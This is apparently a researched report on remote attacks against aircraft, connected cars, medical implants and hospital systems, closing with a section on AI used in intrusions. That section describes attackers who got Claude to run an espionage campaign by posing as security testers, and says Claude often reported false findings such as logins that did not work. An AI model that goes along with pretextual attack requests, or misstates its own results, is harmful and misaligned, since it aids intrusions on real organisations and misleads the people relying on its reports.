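Regulators can act much faster if an approved alternative already exists. In November 2025, Airbus warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data on about 6,000 A320-family aircraft. The month before, a JetBlue flight had suddenly lost altitude, injuring passengers. EASA ordered an immediate correction. For most of the aircraft, this meant going back to an earlier software version, which took a few hours each. Airlines finished nearly all the work within days.

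That solution would fail if the earlier version had the same flaw. The regulator could then ground the aircraft until engineers had a tested repair, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX for 20 months. Grounding protects passengers, but it also means an attacker might cause a long disruption just by proving that a dangerous flaw exists.

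## Can cars be taken over remotely?

A carmaker can replace the software in millions of cars overnight, often without asking a regulator first, whereas changing one line of flight software can take a year. The mobile data link that delivers these updates also gives attackers a possible way in. An attacker can also buy a car and practise on it at home, unlike an airliner.

Researchers have disabled a car's brakes from miles away, but they have much more often unlocked, started or tracked cars. There is no confirmed public case of a malicious outsider remotely taking over the steering or brakes of a moving car.

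### Inside a connected car

A modern car has dozens of small computers, called electronic control units, that control parts such as the engine, the anti-lock brakes and the door locks. They exchange messages over internal networks, most commonly the Controller Area Network (CAN), a design from the 1980s. Every unit on a CAN network receives every message and acts on the ones relevant to it. Basic CAN has no way to check who sent a message, so a unit may act on a forged command as if it were real.

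A car usually connects to the outside through a telematics unit, which contains a mobile modem, or through the infotainment system behind the touchscreen. In many newer cars, a gateway filters messages between these systems and the driving controls, much as a firewall does between an office network and a plant network.

When an owner unlocks the car with a phone app, the command goes to the carmaker's servers, which pass it on to the car's telematics unit. An attacker can therefore attack either the car's computers or the carmaker's servers. Breaking into the car's computers may give an attacker control of the brakes, but it takes detailed study of that model. Someone who breaks into the servers can generally use only the functions the carmaker built into them, which often include unlocking the doors and starting the engine but not steering.

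Unlike a plant such as Natanz, cars are also mass-produced. Cars of the same model leave the factory with nearly the same computers and software, so a method that works on one may work on hundreds of thousands of others, wherever they are.

### From cables to mobile networks

*Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), by Karl Koscher and colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego, was the first thorough study of the problem. In road tests on a disused runway, the researchers disabled a car's brakes and stopped its engine, whatever the driver did. But they first had to connect their equipment to the car, and someone with that much access could sabotage it without hacking, for example by cutting the brake lines.

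A year later, the same group answered this objection in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (Checkoway, McCoy et al., 2011). They accepted that critics had "justifiably" called the need for physical access unrealistic, then looked for ways in from outside. They found several, including Bluetooth and the car's mobile connection, which allowed control over long distances. They didn't name the manufacturer, but WIRED later identified the car as a Chevrolet Impala and reported that General Motors had taken almost five years to protect its vehicles fully.

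### The Jeep on the highway

In July 2015, Charlie Miller, a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek of IOActive took over parts of a Jeep Cherokee from about ten miles away while a WIRED reporter was driving it near St Louis. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) emphasised that nobody had modified the Jeep beforehand, because critics had complained that earlier demonstrations required the attacker to be close to the car.

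The two researchers cut the Jeep's transmission on the highway, so it lost speed in traffic. They tested the brakes later, in an empty lot, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch. Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* places the ditch "alongside the highway", which makes the experiment sound more dangerous than it was. According to the WIRED report quoted in *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving* (Schneier, 2015), the pair could stop the engine and apply or disable the brakes at lower speeds, but could turn the steering wheel only in reverse. In 2016 they turned the wheel at higher speeds, but with a laptop plugged into the car.

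Fortune (2015) reported that the two researchers could take over certain cars "with ease" after a year of work. They spent that year finding a way into the Jeep and learning what its internal messages meant. They had earlier worked on other models using cables. Once they had a working method, attacking another Jeep of the same kind took little extra effort. AI tools that find software flaws could shorten part of the search for a way in.

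The attack required access to the Sprint mobile network, according to CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. Sprint could therefore block this route to every affected car at once, and did so within days. CERT/CC also said that the manufacturer's safety systems made this kind of attack harder but did not fully prevent it.

Miller and Valasek had estimated that up to 471,000 vulnerable vehicles were on the road. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million (Öz, 2026, *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*). The company couldn't repair them over the air, so it mailed USB sticks to owners or had dealers install the update.

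### Tesla, Nissan and a telematics server

In 2016, researchers at the Chinese company Tencent applied the brakes of a moving Tesla Model S from 12 miles away. Tesla said the attack worked only if the car had connected to a malicious Wi-Fi hotspot nearby and someone was using the car's web browser. Tesla sent a fix to its cars over the air within ten days of receiving the researchers' report.

In 2025, the security company PCAutomotive showed that it could turn the steering wheel of a 2020 Nissan Leaf over the internet, even while the car was moving. The attack gave more control over driving than the remote attack on the Jeep had, but an attacker would first have had to get within Bluetooth range of each car.

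In November 2025, IT-Online reported that researchers at the security company Kaspersky had audited one carmaker's systems and used weaknesses in its online services to reach its telematics servers. From there, they were able to install altered software on a car's telematics unit, which gave them access to the CAN network and then to systems including the engine and transmission. The report describes only the "potential" to manipulate critical functions, so it isn't evidence that they controlled a moving car, but it does show that a carmaker's servers can be a path to the driving controls.

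Claims from companies that sell car security need some caution. PlaxidityX, one such company, said it had "easily and quickly" taken control of an electric car, including its safety-critical systems, shortly before production was due to begin. WardsAuto reported that the company got in through insecure Wi-Fi, which has a short range. The manufacturer could still fix the car before selling it.

### Unlocking, starting and tracking

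In June 2024, the researcher Sam Curry and his colleagues found a much easier way to affect many cars. They could send commands to any suitably equipped Kia in about 30 seconds if they knew its licence plate, according to Curry's *Hacking Kia*. They could locate, unlock and start many models, and use the cameras on some, whether or not the owner subscribed to Kia's online service. Kia fixed the flaws and told the researchers that nobody had exploited them maliciously.

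That November, Curry and Shubham Shah got into a website that Subaru's employees used to manage connected cars in the United States, Canada and Japan. *Hacking Subaru* reports that they could unlock and start cars and see each car's location history for the past year, accurate to within five metres. When they unlocked a friend's car with her permission, she received no alert. Subaru fixed the vulnerability within 24 hours.

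Shah and Curry published similar findings about two unnamed brands in November 2026. *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that an administration console on the brands' login servers still had its default password, the same basic failure that exposed many water controllers. The researchers unlocked and started a test car with its owner present, and wrote that they could have signed in as any customer on the affected systems. The carmakers fixed the problem about two hours after hearing of it. Shah also described a separate flaw in one brand's Australian systems but didn't say whether the company had repaired it. The researchers didn't say whether criminals had used the flaws, or whether they had checked for such use.

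| Demonstration | Effect on driving | Other functions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Jeep Cherokee, 2015 | Engine, transmission and brakes; steering only in reverse | Location |
| Tesla Model S, 2016 | Brakes while moving | Door locks and other body controls |
| Nissan Leaf, 2025 | Steering while moving | Doors, horn and location |
| Kia, 2024 | None reported | Location, locks, engine start and some cameras |
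| Subaru, 2024 | None reported | Location history, locks and engine start |
| Two unnamed brands, 2026 | None reported | Location, locks and engine start |

The Kia and Subaru services could also stop an engine remotely, but Curry doesn't report doing this while somebody was driving. In an owner's app, the command normally turns off an engine that was started remotely. A few manufacturers offer services that slow a stolen car at the request of the police, so some companies' servers can affect moving vehicles.

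Unlocking and tracking can still put people in danger. A stalker could use a year of someone's location data to find their home, workplace and regular appointments. A thief could find a car and drive it away. SecurityWeek reports that the researcher Eaton Zveare was able to use a dealers' website to transfer a friend's car to his own account, then track, unlock and start it.

*Uppkopplade bilar sårbara för hackerattacker* (University of Gothenburg, 2026) warns that security flaws have moved from cars' own computers to the apps and cloud services the cars use. More than a third of the flaws the researchers counted in connected-car software were in these external services (McRae, *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers*, 2026). Almost two-thirds were elsewhere, so carmakers can't neglect the vehicles themselves. The count is also a poor measure of danger, because one flaw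 that lets an attacker reach the brakes matters more than many that reveal a customer's address.

### Have criminals done it?

Criminals attack cars' internal networks mostly to steal the cars. Some thieves reach the wiring from outside and send false messages that unlock the doors and start the engine. They have to be standing beside the car, and they have no interest in crashing it.

The clearest case of a malicious remote attack on cars happened in Austin, Texas, in 2010. More than 100 drivers found that their cars wouldn't start or wouldn't stop honking. A car dealer had fitted the cars with devices that let it disable a car if the customer missed payments. Police arrested a former employee who had allegedly got into the system with a colleague's login. The devices couldn't stop an engine already running. Like Vitek Boden at Maroochy Shire, the suspect had inside knowledge.

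People have also suspected hacking in fatal crashes. After the American journalist Michael Hastings died in a car crash in 2013, Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser, said the crash was "consistent with" a cyberattack. Police found no evidence of foul play. Investigators might miss a well-hidden attack, especially if a crash destroyed the computers, but this isn't evidence that one has happened. Reports from 2026 on car hacking, including Öz's in October, still use the Jeep experiment as their example.

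Motive probably partly explains the lack of known cases. A person who wants to kill one driver has simpler ways to do it, and a thief wants the car intact. A state that could stop thousands of cars might save that ability for a war.

### Stopping a whole fleet

Stopping a car remotely is easier than driving it remotely. To deliberately steer a car into something, an attacker would need to control the steering, know what was around the car, and react in time. Carscoops' *The Car-Hacking Threat Is Real, Just Not The One Hollywood Sold You* (2026) considers mass immobilisation and data theft more realistic than hijacking, and gives the example of police cars or buses that will not start.

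Tests by the Oslo transport company Ruter found that the manufacturer of some Chinese-built electric buses could reach certain systems over a mobile connection, which it used for updates and diagnostics. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could in theory disable a bus, but found no sign that anyone had done so. Britain and Denmark began their own reviews.

The consequences would depend on where and when the vehicles stopped. Physicists at Georgia Tech calculated in 2019 that randomly stalling about 20% of the cars in Manhattan at rush hour would bring traffic to a halt, and that stalling about 10% would seriously delay emergency vehicles. In most cities, an attacker would need to affect several brands to reach those levels, unless one fleet made up much of the traffic. The Jeep experiment suggests that some attacks might make a car suddenly lose power on a fast road, which would be more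 dangerous than preventing it from starting.

Fleet-wide failures matter more for robotaxis, which have no human driver. A passenger may not be able to reach the brakes, and many robotaxis depend on one company for instructions. In 2022, hackers caused a traffic jam in Moscow by sending dozens of taxis from the Russian company Yandex to the same place. The taxis had human drivers, and the hackers interfered only with the bookings. The same attack would work on robotaxis without having to fool any drivers.

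Central support can also fail without an attacker. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo robotaxis stopped in the streets. Waymo said the cars had sent a surge of requests for remote staff to confirm what to do, which caused delays. These staff answer questions and suggest routes but don't steer the cars, so an intruder in that system would have less control than a driver. The intruder might still be able to confuse or delay many vehicles.

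Remote driving gives people at a distance much more control. The German company Vay delivers rental cars to customers in Las Vegas by having drivers steer and brake them from a control station over mobile networks. Because these cars are normally steered from a distance, the company has to verify who is sending the commands and make sure the car stops safely if the connection fails. No hacker is publicly confirmed to have caused a crash through a robotaxi's support link or a remote-driving service.

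### What the rules certify

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of selling new vehicles in countries that apply it. The European Union has required it for new models since July 2022 and for all new cars since July 2024. Japan also applies it, and South Korea has similar requirements.

A manufacturer must first show an approval authority that it has a cybersecurity management system, a set of procedures for finding and dealing with risks during development, production and use. The certificate lasts up to three years. The manufacturer must then show for each vehicle type that it has assessed the risks, added suitable protections and tested them. It must also watch for attacks after sale and report to the authority at least once a year.

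ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary engineering standard from 2021, explains how to do much of this work, including how to identify threats, judge how serious they are and decide what to do about them. It doesn't prescribe particular technology. Manufacturers use the standard to support their case for approval, and they can require by contract that suppliers follow it. It doesn't cover servers outside the vehicle, although Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to consider threats from them.

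An approval authority examines the manufacturer's evidence and tests a sample of the protections, much as the FAA relies on what aircraft manufacturers tell it. Neither document certifies that the car can't be hacked. Subaru's flaw affected cars in Japan, where the regulation already applied to new models, so approval doesn't guarantee that a manufacturer's employee website is well protected.

The regulation did lead Porsche to stop selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024, because the company didn't want to redesign the car's electronics to comply. But the rules don't require owners to replace the many older cars already on the road.

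The United States doesn't apply Regulation 155. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. The road safety regulator's cybersecurity advice is voluntary, but the regulator can demand a recall if a flaw makes a car unsafe. A Commerce Department rule from January 2025 bars certain connected-car software and hardware linked to China or Russia, starting with software in 2027 models. The rule addresses the risk that a foreign government could use a manufacturer's access to cars, but it wouldn't stop a criminal who broke into an American company's servers. China has its own mandatory cybersecurity standard, which has applied to new models since January 2026.

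### Updates over the air

Remote updates let a carmaker fix a serious flaw before many attackers have had time to use it, as Tesla did in 2016. Without them, the carmaker has to wait for owners to visit a dealer, which some never do. In *Your next car's software update could become its biggest security risk*, Pal (2026) reports experts' warnings that these updates also create national security risks, because an attacker who controlled the update system could reach every car that accepts its updates.

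Carmakers try to prevent malicious updates by signing each update with a secret cryptographic key, so that the car can reject software from anyone else. An attacker would have to steal the key, get the company to sign malicious code, or find a flaw in how the car checks signatures. Carmakers can also send an update to a small group of cars first and stop if something goes wrong. This limits the damage from faulty updates and clumsy attacks, but malicious code could stay inactive until most of the fleet had installed it.

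In October 2025, Jeep released a faulty software update for its Wrangler 4xe hybrids, and some owners reported losing power while driving. Nobody had attacked the company. Protections against forged software didn't stop the update because it came from Jeep itself. Jeep withdrew the update and sent out a correction.

Slow repair of security flaws is a more certain danger than a compromised update system, because researchers keep finding flaws in cars, while nobody is known to have hijacked a carmaker's updates to cause a crash. But a hijacked update could do far more harm at worst, so the signing keys and servers used for updates need stronger protection than any single car.

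Carmakers don't update or protect some of the equipment installed in their cars. In 2026, researchers at UC San Diego found a flaw in anti-theft devices that dealers had installed in about 2 million cars. A thief within Bluetooth range could exploit the flaw to unlock the doors. The company behind the devices released a fix on 20 July, but owners have to download an app to get it, and many don't know their car is affected.

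## Can medical devices be made to harm patients remotely?

Most of the attacks researchers have demonstrated on implants and insulin pumps require the attacker to be nearby, as does exploiting the flaw in a car's anti-theft device. Hacking a medical device could do more direct harm, because these devices act on the body. Researchers have switched off a defibrillator's treatment and made an insulin pump empty itself, but there is no publicly confirmed case of anyone hacking a medical device to hurt a patient.

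Attacks on hospitals' ordinary computers have done more documented harm than attacks on medical devices. In 2025, a London hospital trust said that ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, had contributed to a patient's death.

### How close an attacker has to be

The meaning of "remote" depends on the kind of device. Implants have radios so that doctors can adjust them without surgery. Many also send readings to a bedside unit or a phone, which passes them to the clinic over the internet. Hospital equipment, such as the infusion pumps that deliver drugs into a vein, often connects to the hospital's network.

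| Type of device | Where the attacker could be | Patients at risk from one attack |
|---|---|---|
| Implant or insulin pump with short-range radio | A few centimetres to about 90 metres away in published demonstrations | Usually one |
| Device linked to a home unit or phone | Near the patient, or possibly anywhere if the home unit, phone or manufacturer's servers are vulnerable | One, or many through the servers |
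| Networked hospital equipment | Anywhere, after getting into the hospital's network | Potentially everyone connected to the same model |

An AI agent could try to reach a hospital's infusion pumps over the network, but to attack an implant that has only short-range radio, it would need a transmitter near the patient.

### A defibrillator on a laboratory bench

An implantable defibrillator monitors the heart and shocks it if the rhythm becomes dangerous. In *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*, Daniel Halperin and colleagues (2008) studied one outside a patient's body. They recorded its radio traffic with a doctor's programming device, worked out what some of the messages meant, and then sent their own messages with commercially available radio equipment.

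The researchers could read the patient's name and diagnosis, switch off the defibrillator's treatments, and order a shock that could set off a dangerous heart rhythm. Doctors use this kind of shock to check that a defibrillator works. The transmitter was only a few centimetres from the defibrillator, and the researchers didn't test how far away it would work.

A password could lock out an emergency doctor in another city who needs to reprogram an unconscious patient's implant. Halperin and colleagues suggested an alarm that would sound when someone communicated with the implant. It would draw power from the incoming radio signal, so it wouldn't drain the implant's battery.

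Such a short range is better suited to attacking a particular person than to harming patients at random. Former US vice president Dick Cheney later said his doctor had disabled his defibrillator's wireless function in 2007 because of the risk of assassination.

### Insulin pumps

In August 2011, Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with diabetes, showed that he could send commands to his own insulin pump by radio, provided he knew its serial number. A few months later, Barnaby Jack of the security company McAfee showed that he could find and control certain pumps from up to 300 feet (about 90 metres) away without knowing their serial numbers beforehand. He could make a pump deliver its whole supply of insulin, which could kill the user.

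Medtronic recalled its older MiniMed pumps for a weakness of this kind in June 2019, about eight years after the first demonstrations. According to the American College of Physicians' *Cybersecurity warning issued for certain insulin pumps* (2019), some 4,000 American patients may have been affected. Medtronic couldn't update the pumps' software, so it offered patients different pumps. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Medtronic MiniMed insulin pumps have Class I recall for cybersecurity risks* (2019) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put the recall in its most serious class. An attacker could have made a pump deliver too much insulin or none, and either can be fatal.

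The delay also had non-technical causes. WIRED reported that researchers Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts pressed for action for well over a year before building a phone app to show officials how easily someone could control the pumps. Some patients also had a reason to keep the old models, because the weak radio security let them connect the pump to homemade software that adjusted their insulin automatically, before many commercial products could do so. Medtronic was still contacting customers about the recall in January 2023, according to the FDA.

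A later Medtronic pump series, the MiniMed 600, was harder to attack. In 2022, the FDA warned that someone could interfere with its insulin delivery, but only if they were nearby while the user was pairing the pump with another component. The FDA lists this alert on its *Cybersecurity* page.

Ordinary faults have injured far more insulin pump users than hackers are known to have. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that some Tandem Mobi pumps wrongly detected a blockage and stopped delivering insulin until the user responded to an alarm. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths. The fault shows that interrupting insulin can hurt people even when the pump warns them.

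### The St. Jude dispute and the pacemaker update

In August 2016, the investment firm Muddy Waters published claims that heart devices made by St. Jude Medical were easy to hack. It had bet that St. Jude's share price would fall, and MedSec, the security company that found the flaws, stood to share the profits. St. Jude denied the claims and sued for defamation (The Washington Times, 2017). Researchers at the University of Michigan also questioned part of the evidence, because a supposed sign of a successful attack could appear on a device that wasn't connected to a heart.

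Muddy Waters had an obvious motive to exaggerate, but St. Jude's devices had real flaws. In January 2017, the FDA confirmed that someone could alter the company's Merlin@home bedside transmitter and use it to send commands to an implant. This could drain the battery or cause incorrect pacing or shocks. The transmitter had an internet connection, but that doesn't mean anyone had shown they could harm patients from another country. Bishop Fox, a security firm working for Muddy Waters' side in the lawsuit, tested attacks from about ten feet.

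Abbott, which had bought St. Jude, fixed the transmitters through their internet connections, but the pacemakers took longer. In August 2017, Abbott released new software for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. SC Magazine's *Abbott Laboratories securing vulnerable pacemakers with firmware and software updates* cites a BBC figure of 745,000 worldwide. The update made external devices prove they were authorised before communicating with the pacemaker. CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* reports that a third-party security firm confirmed that the update addressed the flaws.

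The update took about three minutes but required a clinic visit. Based on earlier updates, the FDA estimated a 0.003% risk that a pacemaker would lose all function and a 0.023% risk that it would lose its programmed settings. If every American patient had received the update, about 14 pacemakers would have failed and just over 100 would have needed their settings restored.

There were no known attacks to compare with those numbers. The American Hospital Association (2017) reported that the FDA told doctors to discuss the risks with each patient at the next scheduled visit, and advised against removing pacemakers as a precaution. For patients whose hearts depended on the pacemaker for every beat, the agency suggested doing the update somewhere with emergency pacing equipment. If a pacemaker fails during an update, the patient may need an operation.

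### Infusion pumps and patient monitors

An attacker doesn't need to be near the patient if the device is on a hospital network. In 2015, Hospira and an independent researcher confirmed that someone could access Hospira's Symbiq infusion pump through a hospital's network. The FDA urged hospitals to stop using the pump, because a change in the dose could seriously harm a patient. In 2021, McAfee researchers showed that they could alter the dose on a B. Braun infusion pump, but only while the pump was idle and after they had reached the hospital's local network. Segmenting the network helps keep an intruder with a receptionist's stolen login away from the pumps.

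On 30 January 2025, US agencies warned about the Chinese company Contec's CMS8000, a bedside monitor that displays vital signs such as heartbeat and blood pressure. FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) explains that an intruder could crash the monitor or corrupt its data, and could do so to every vulnerable Contec monitor on a network at once. The monitor also sent patient data outside the hospital once it was connected to the internet.

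A monitor doesn't treat anyone, so the danger depends on what staff do with its readings. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) warns that a malfunctioning monitor could lead staff to respond wrongly. A nurse might give a drug to correct a blood pressure that was normal, or miss that a patient's heart was failing. Someone at the bedside can check a pulse by hand, but a nurse watching 20 patients from a central station depends more on the screens.

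CISA called the flaw a backdoor, meaning a hidden way around the security controls. But the security company Claroty, in *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?*, concluded that it was most likely insecure design, mainly because the suspicious internet address appeared openly in the product's manuals. This seems more likely, since a spy would have little reason to print the address. Even an unintentional flaw would still leave patients exposed to anyone who found it.

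The FDA told users to disconnect Contec's monitors from networks, and told those who needed remote monitoring to stop using the devices. Contec's patch, which the agency announced in July 2025, removed the networking function. That stops remote attacks, but staff must stand near the monitor to read it.

### Warnings from late 2026

Recent warnings have mostly concerned software that handles patient data, rather than the devices that treat patients. *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the maker of IntelePACS, a widely used program for medical images, recalled it over a critical security flaw that put patients' diagnostic records at risk. *CISA ICS Advisory / ICS Medical Advisory（2026年12月01日）* (Japan Vulnerability Notes, 2026) lists CISA's medical advisories of 1 December, which cover Mirth Connect, a program that passes records between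 hospital systems, and a software toolkit for medical images. An altered scan or test result could lead to the wrong treatment even if no treatment device is compromised.

Attackers have also targeted fridges and freezers in European supermarkets and blood banks, and US agencies then issued advice on protecting cooling systems in early November (Arghire, 2026, *US Agencies Urge Organizations to Harden Refrigeration Controllers*). Coker (2026) reports in *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks* that hackers changed the temperatures of supermarket systems exposed to the internet. Donated blood spoils if it gets too warm, so similar tampering at a blood bank could delay transfusions. A separate thermometer and alarm would give staff a good chance of noticing.

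### Has anyone deliberately hurt a patient this way?

The FDA says it knows of no injuries or deaths from cybersecurity incidents related to the device alerts it issued between 2013 and January 2025, and of no one purposely targeting specific devices in clinical use. The alerts concern pacemakers, insulin pumps, infusion pumps and monitors, so they cover most of the best-known research.

A lack of reported attacks is weaker evidence than a search for attacks that found none. Insulin users sometimes have dangerously low blood sugar for ordinary reasons, and an older pump may keep no record of who sent a command, so a doctor would have little reason to suspect hacking. An attack on many patients at once would be harder to miss.

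Malware has disabled medical equipment without anyone targeting a particular patient. The WannaCry ransomware, which spread worldwide in May 2017, infected some medical devices as well as hospitals' office computers. In those cases, the danger was that staff lost equipment they needed.

### Deaths during ransomware attacks

In September 2020, ransomware disabled computers at the university hospital in Düsseldorf, Germany. The attackers seem to have meant to hit the affiliated university, and they handed over the decryption key when police told them they had hit a hospital. Meanwhile, an ambulance carrying a 78-year-old woman with a serious aortic condition had to go to Wuppertal instead. The detour delayed her treatment by about an hour, and she died.

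News reports called the patient's death the first from ransomware, and prosecutors investigated the attackers for negligent homicide. They later dropped that part of the case because she was so ill that she might have died anyway, and they couldn't show that the delay had made a difference. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) cites the attack as an example of the possible effects of delayed care, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

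In a lawsuit, a mother alleged that her baby suffered a fatal brain injury at an Alabama hospital in 2019 because ransomware had cut off the fetal heart readings at the nurses' station. The hospital denied responsibility.

The Synnovis case has stronger official support. Synnovis runs blood tests for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London, and ransomware disabled its systems on 3 June 2024. Hospitals couldn't match blood to patients as quickly as usual, so they relied more on type O, which is safer to give when there isn't time for a full match. The Independent's *Cyber attack on hospitals ‘contributed to patient death’* (2025) reports more than 10,000 cancelled appointments across two hospital trusts. Digital Watch's *NHS patient death linked to cyber attack delays* adds that the attack delayed 1,100 cancer treatments and postponed more than 1,000 operations.

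In June 2025, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust said a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors. The trust didn't say the patient would otherwise have lived. Claims Journal called this the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death.

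Individual cases will always be hard to prove, so some researchers have looked for extra deaths across many patients. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay, 2023) used records from Medicare, the US government insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. It found that ransomware attacks raised the chance of dying in hospital from roughly 3 in 100 to 4 in 100 for patients already admitted when the attack began. It estimated that attacks between 2016 and 2021 killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients.

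A hospital under attack turns people away, so those who arrive later may be sicker or healthier than usual, which could itself change the death rate. Studying patients who had already been admitted avoids this problem. The estimate still relies on a fairly small number of attacks. It also leaves out younger patients with other insurance and people whose ambulances went elsewhere, so the full toll could be higher.

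A ransomware attack on one hospital can also affect its neighbours. Christian Dameff and colleagues (2023) studied two emergency departments in San Diego while ransomware disrupted a nearby hospital group. The departments' confirmed stroke cases rose from 22 in the four weeks before the attack to 47 in the four weeks after it began. A 2024 follow-up found that, among people whose hearts stopped outside hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% before the attack to 4.5%. The study covered only a few dozen cardiac arrests, so chance may explain much of the drop.

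These attackers stopped hospitals from using ordinary computers, and patients who needed urgent care had to wait. None of the attackers needed to understand a pacemaker or an infusion pump. On present evidence, a remote attack is much more likely to kill a patient by delaying care than by sending a false command to a device.

### What US law requires of new devices

Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it took effect on 29 March 2023. It covers any "cyber device", which the law defines as one that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA considers a device able to connect to the internet if it has Bluetooth or a USB port, even if the manufacturer never intended anyone to connect it.

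A manufacturer applying to sell such a device must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing flaws after sale, including a way to handle reports from outside researchers. It must have procedures that provide "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems, such as update servers, are secure. It must release patches on a regular schedule, and as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks. It must also list the device's software components, so when someone discovers a flaw in a common component, a hospital can check which of its devices contain it.

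The FDA has been able to reject applications that lack this information since October 2023, according to Medical Device Network's *FDA could intensify focus on medtech cybersecurity in 2026*. The FDA's guidance also recommends security testing and asks manufacturers to explain how their design would prevent an attack from harming many patients at once. Unlike section 524B, the guidance isn't binding. The latest version, from February 2026, made only minor changes (DLA Piper, 2026).

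As with aircraft and cars, approval rests largely on the manufacturer's own evidence, but the FDA has begun to punish companies that handle flaws poorly after sale. MedCrypt's *From QMSR to the EU CRA* (2026) describes a warning letter, published in January, to the insulin pump maker Beta Bionics. The company had fixed a vulnerability but hadn't reported the correction within the required ten working days. MedCrypt, which sells security products to device makers, believes this was the first public FDA warning letter to cite a cybersecurity failure.

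European law also requires device makers to protect against unauthorised access. The EU's new Cyber Resilience Act exempts products already covered by the EU's medical device rules, but MedCrypt expects the Act to cover many of the phone apps and online services that connect to those products. Manufacturers of products the Act covers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026.

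### The devices already in use

Section 524B applies when a manufacturer asks the FDA to approve or clear a device, including some modified versions of older devices. It doesn't require hospitals to retire equipment they already own. According to Englert, the Contec monitor came on the market around 2005, nearly two decades before the law took effect. The FDA can warn people about an older device or seek a recall, but the manufacturer may be unable to patch it, as with the recalled Medtronic pumps.

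Even when a patch exists, hospitals can be slow to install it. Hodson (2026), in *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Contract to Boost Cyber Resilience in Healthcare Devices*, reports that critical security updates to hospital equipment take an average of 491 days and that 53% of the equipment has critical vulnerabilities. These figures come from a company developing tools to solve the problem, and a critical vulnerability doesn't necessarily let anyone hurt a patient. But the company plausibly attributes the delay to short-staffed security teams and to clinicians' worry that updates will interrupt their work.

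Hospitals have more influence over what they buy next. MedCrypt cites a 2026 survey by the security company RunSafe in which 56% of healthcare organisations had rejected a device on security grounds, up from 46% a year earlier. The FDA recommends that manufacturers have a process, agreed in advance, for passing the risk to users when devices remain in service after support ends. A large hospital may be able to isolate an old infusion pump from the rest of its network, but a patient with an unsupported device at home has few ways to manage that risk.

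## How has AI been used against industrial systems so far?

Attackers have used AI to look for a way into a water utility's controls and to write scripts aimed at industrial controllers. As of early December 2026, no public investigation had confirmed that AI helped an attacker cause a physical effect in an industrial system. AI agents have caused physical effects in a laboratory, as Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*. The evidence from real attacks ranges from an attacker's recovered files to brief official statements that outsiders can't check.

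### The precedent in office networks

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that somebody was using its Claude AI models to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, government agencies and chemical manufacturers. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

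Bengio and colleagues noted that AI did 80–90% of the work in this campaign. People chose the targets, and Claude surveyed each network, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. A person reviewed the results before letting the attack go ahead. In one example, Claude worked on a break-in for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes on it. People also decided when Claude could use stolen logins and which data to keep. To get Claude to cooperate, the attackers pretended to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences.

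Claude often gave its operators false results. It claimed to have obtained logins that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its work, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Such mistakes mostly waste time in an office network, but in a plant, an attacker who is wrong about what a controller does could trip the shutdown system and alert the staff.

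Anthropic doesn't mention any attempt to reach industrial controls, and it doesn't say whether the chemical manufacturers were among the organisations breached. The group was after information. The case matters for industrial systems because an intruder often has to get through the office network to reach the controls, and here a few people were able to try breaking into many organisations' networks at once.

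Outsiders can't verify much of this account. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) notes that independent researchers disputed it because Anthropic published none of the technical traces that would let other companies look for the same attackers.

### The Monterrey water utility

The evidence from Mexico is much better, because the security company Gambit Security recovered the attacker's files from servers the attacker had controlled. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government organisations. According to Check Point Research, the files include 1,088 instructions from a single operator, which led the AI to run 5,317 commands, or about five per instruction.

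One victim was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area. Gambit asked Dragos to examine that intrusion. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 recovered files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

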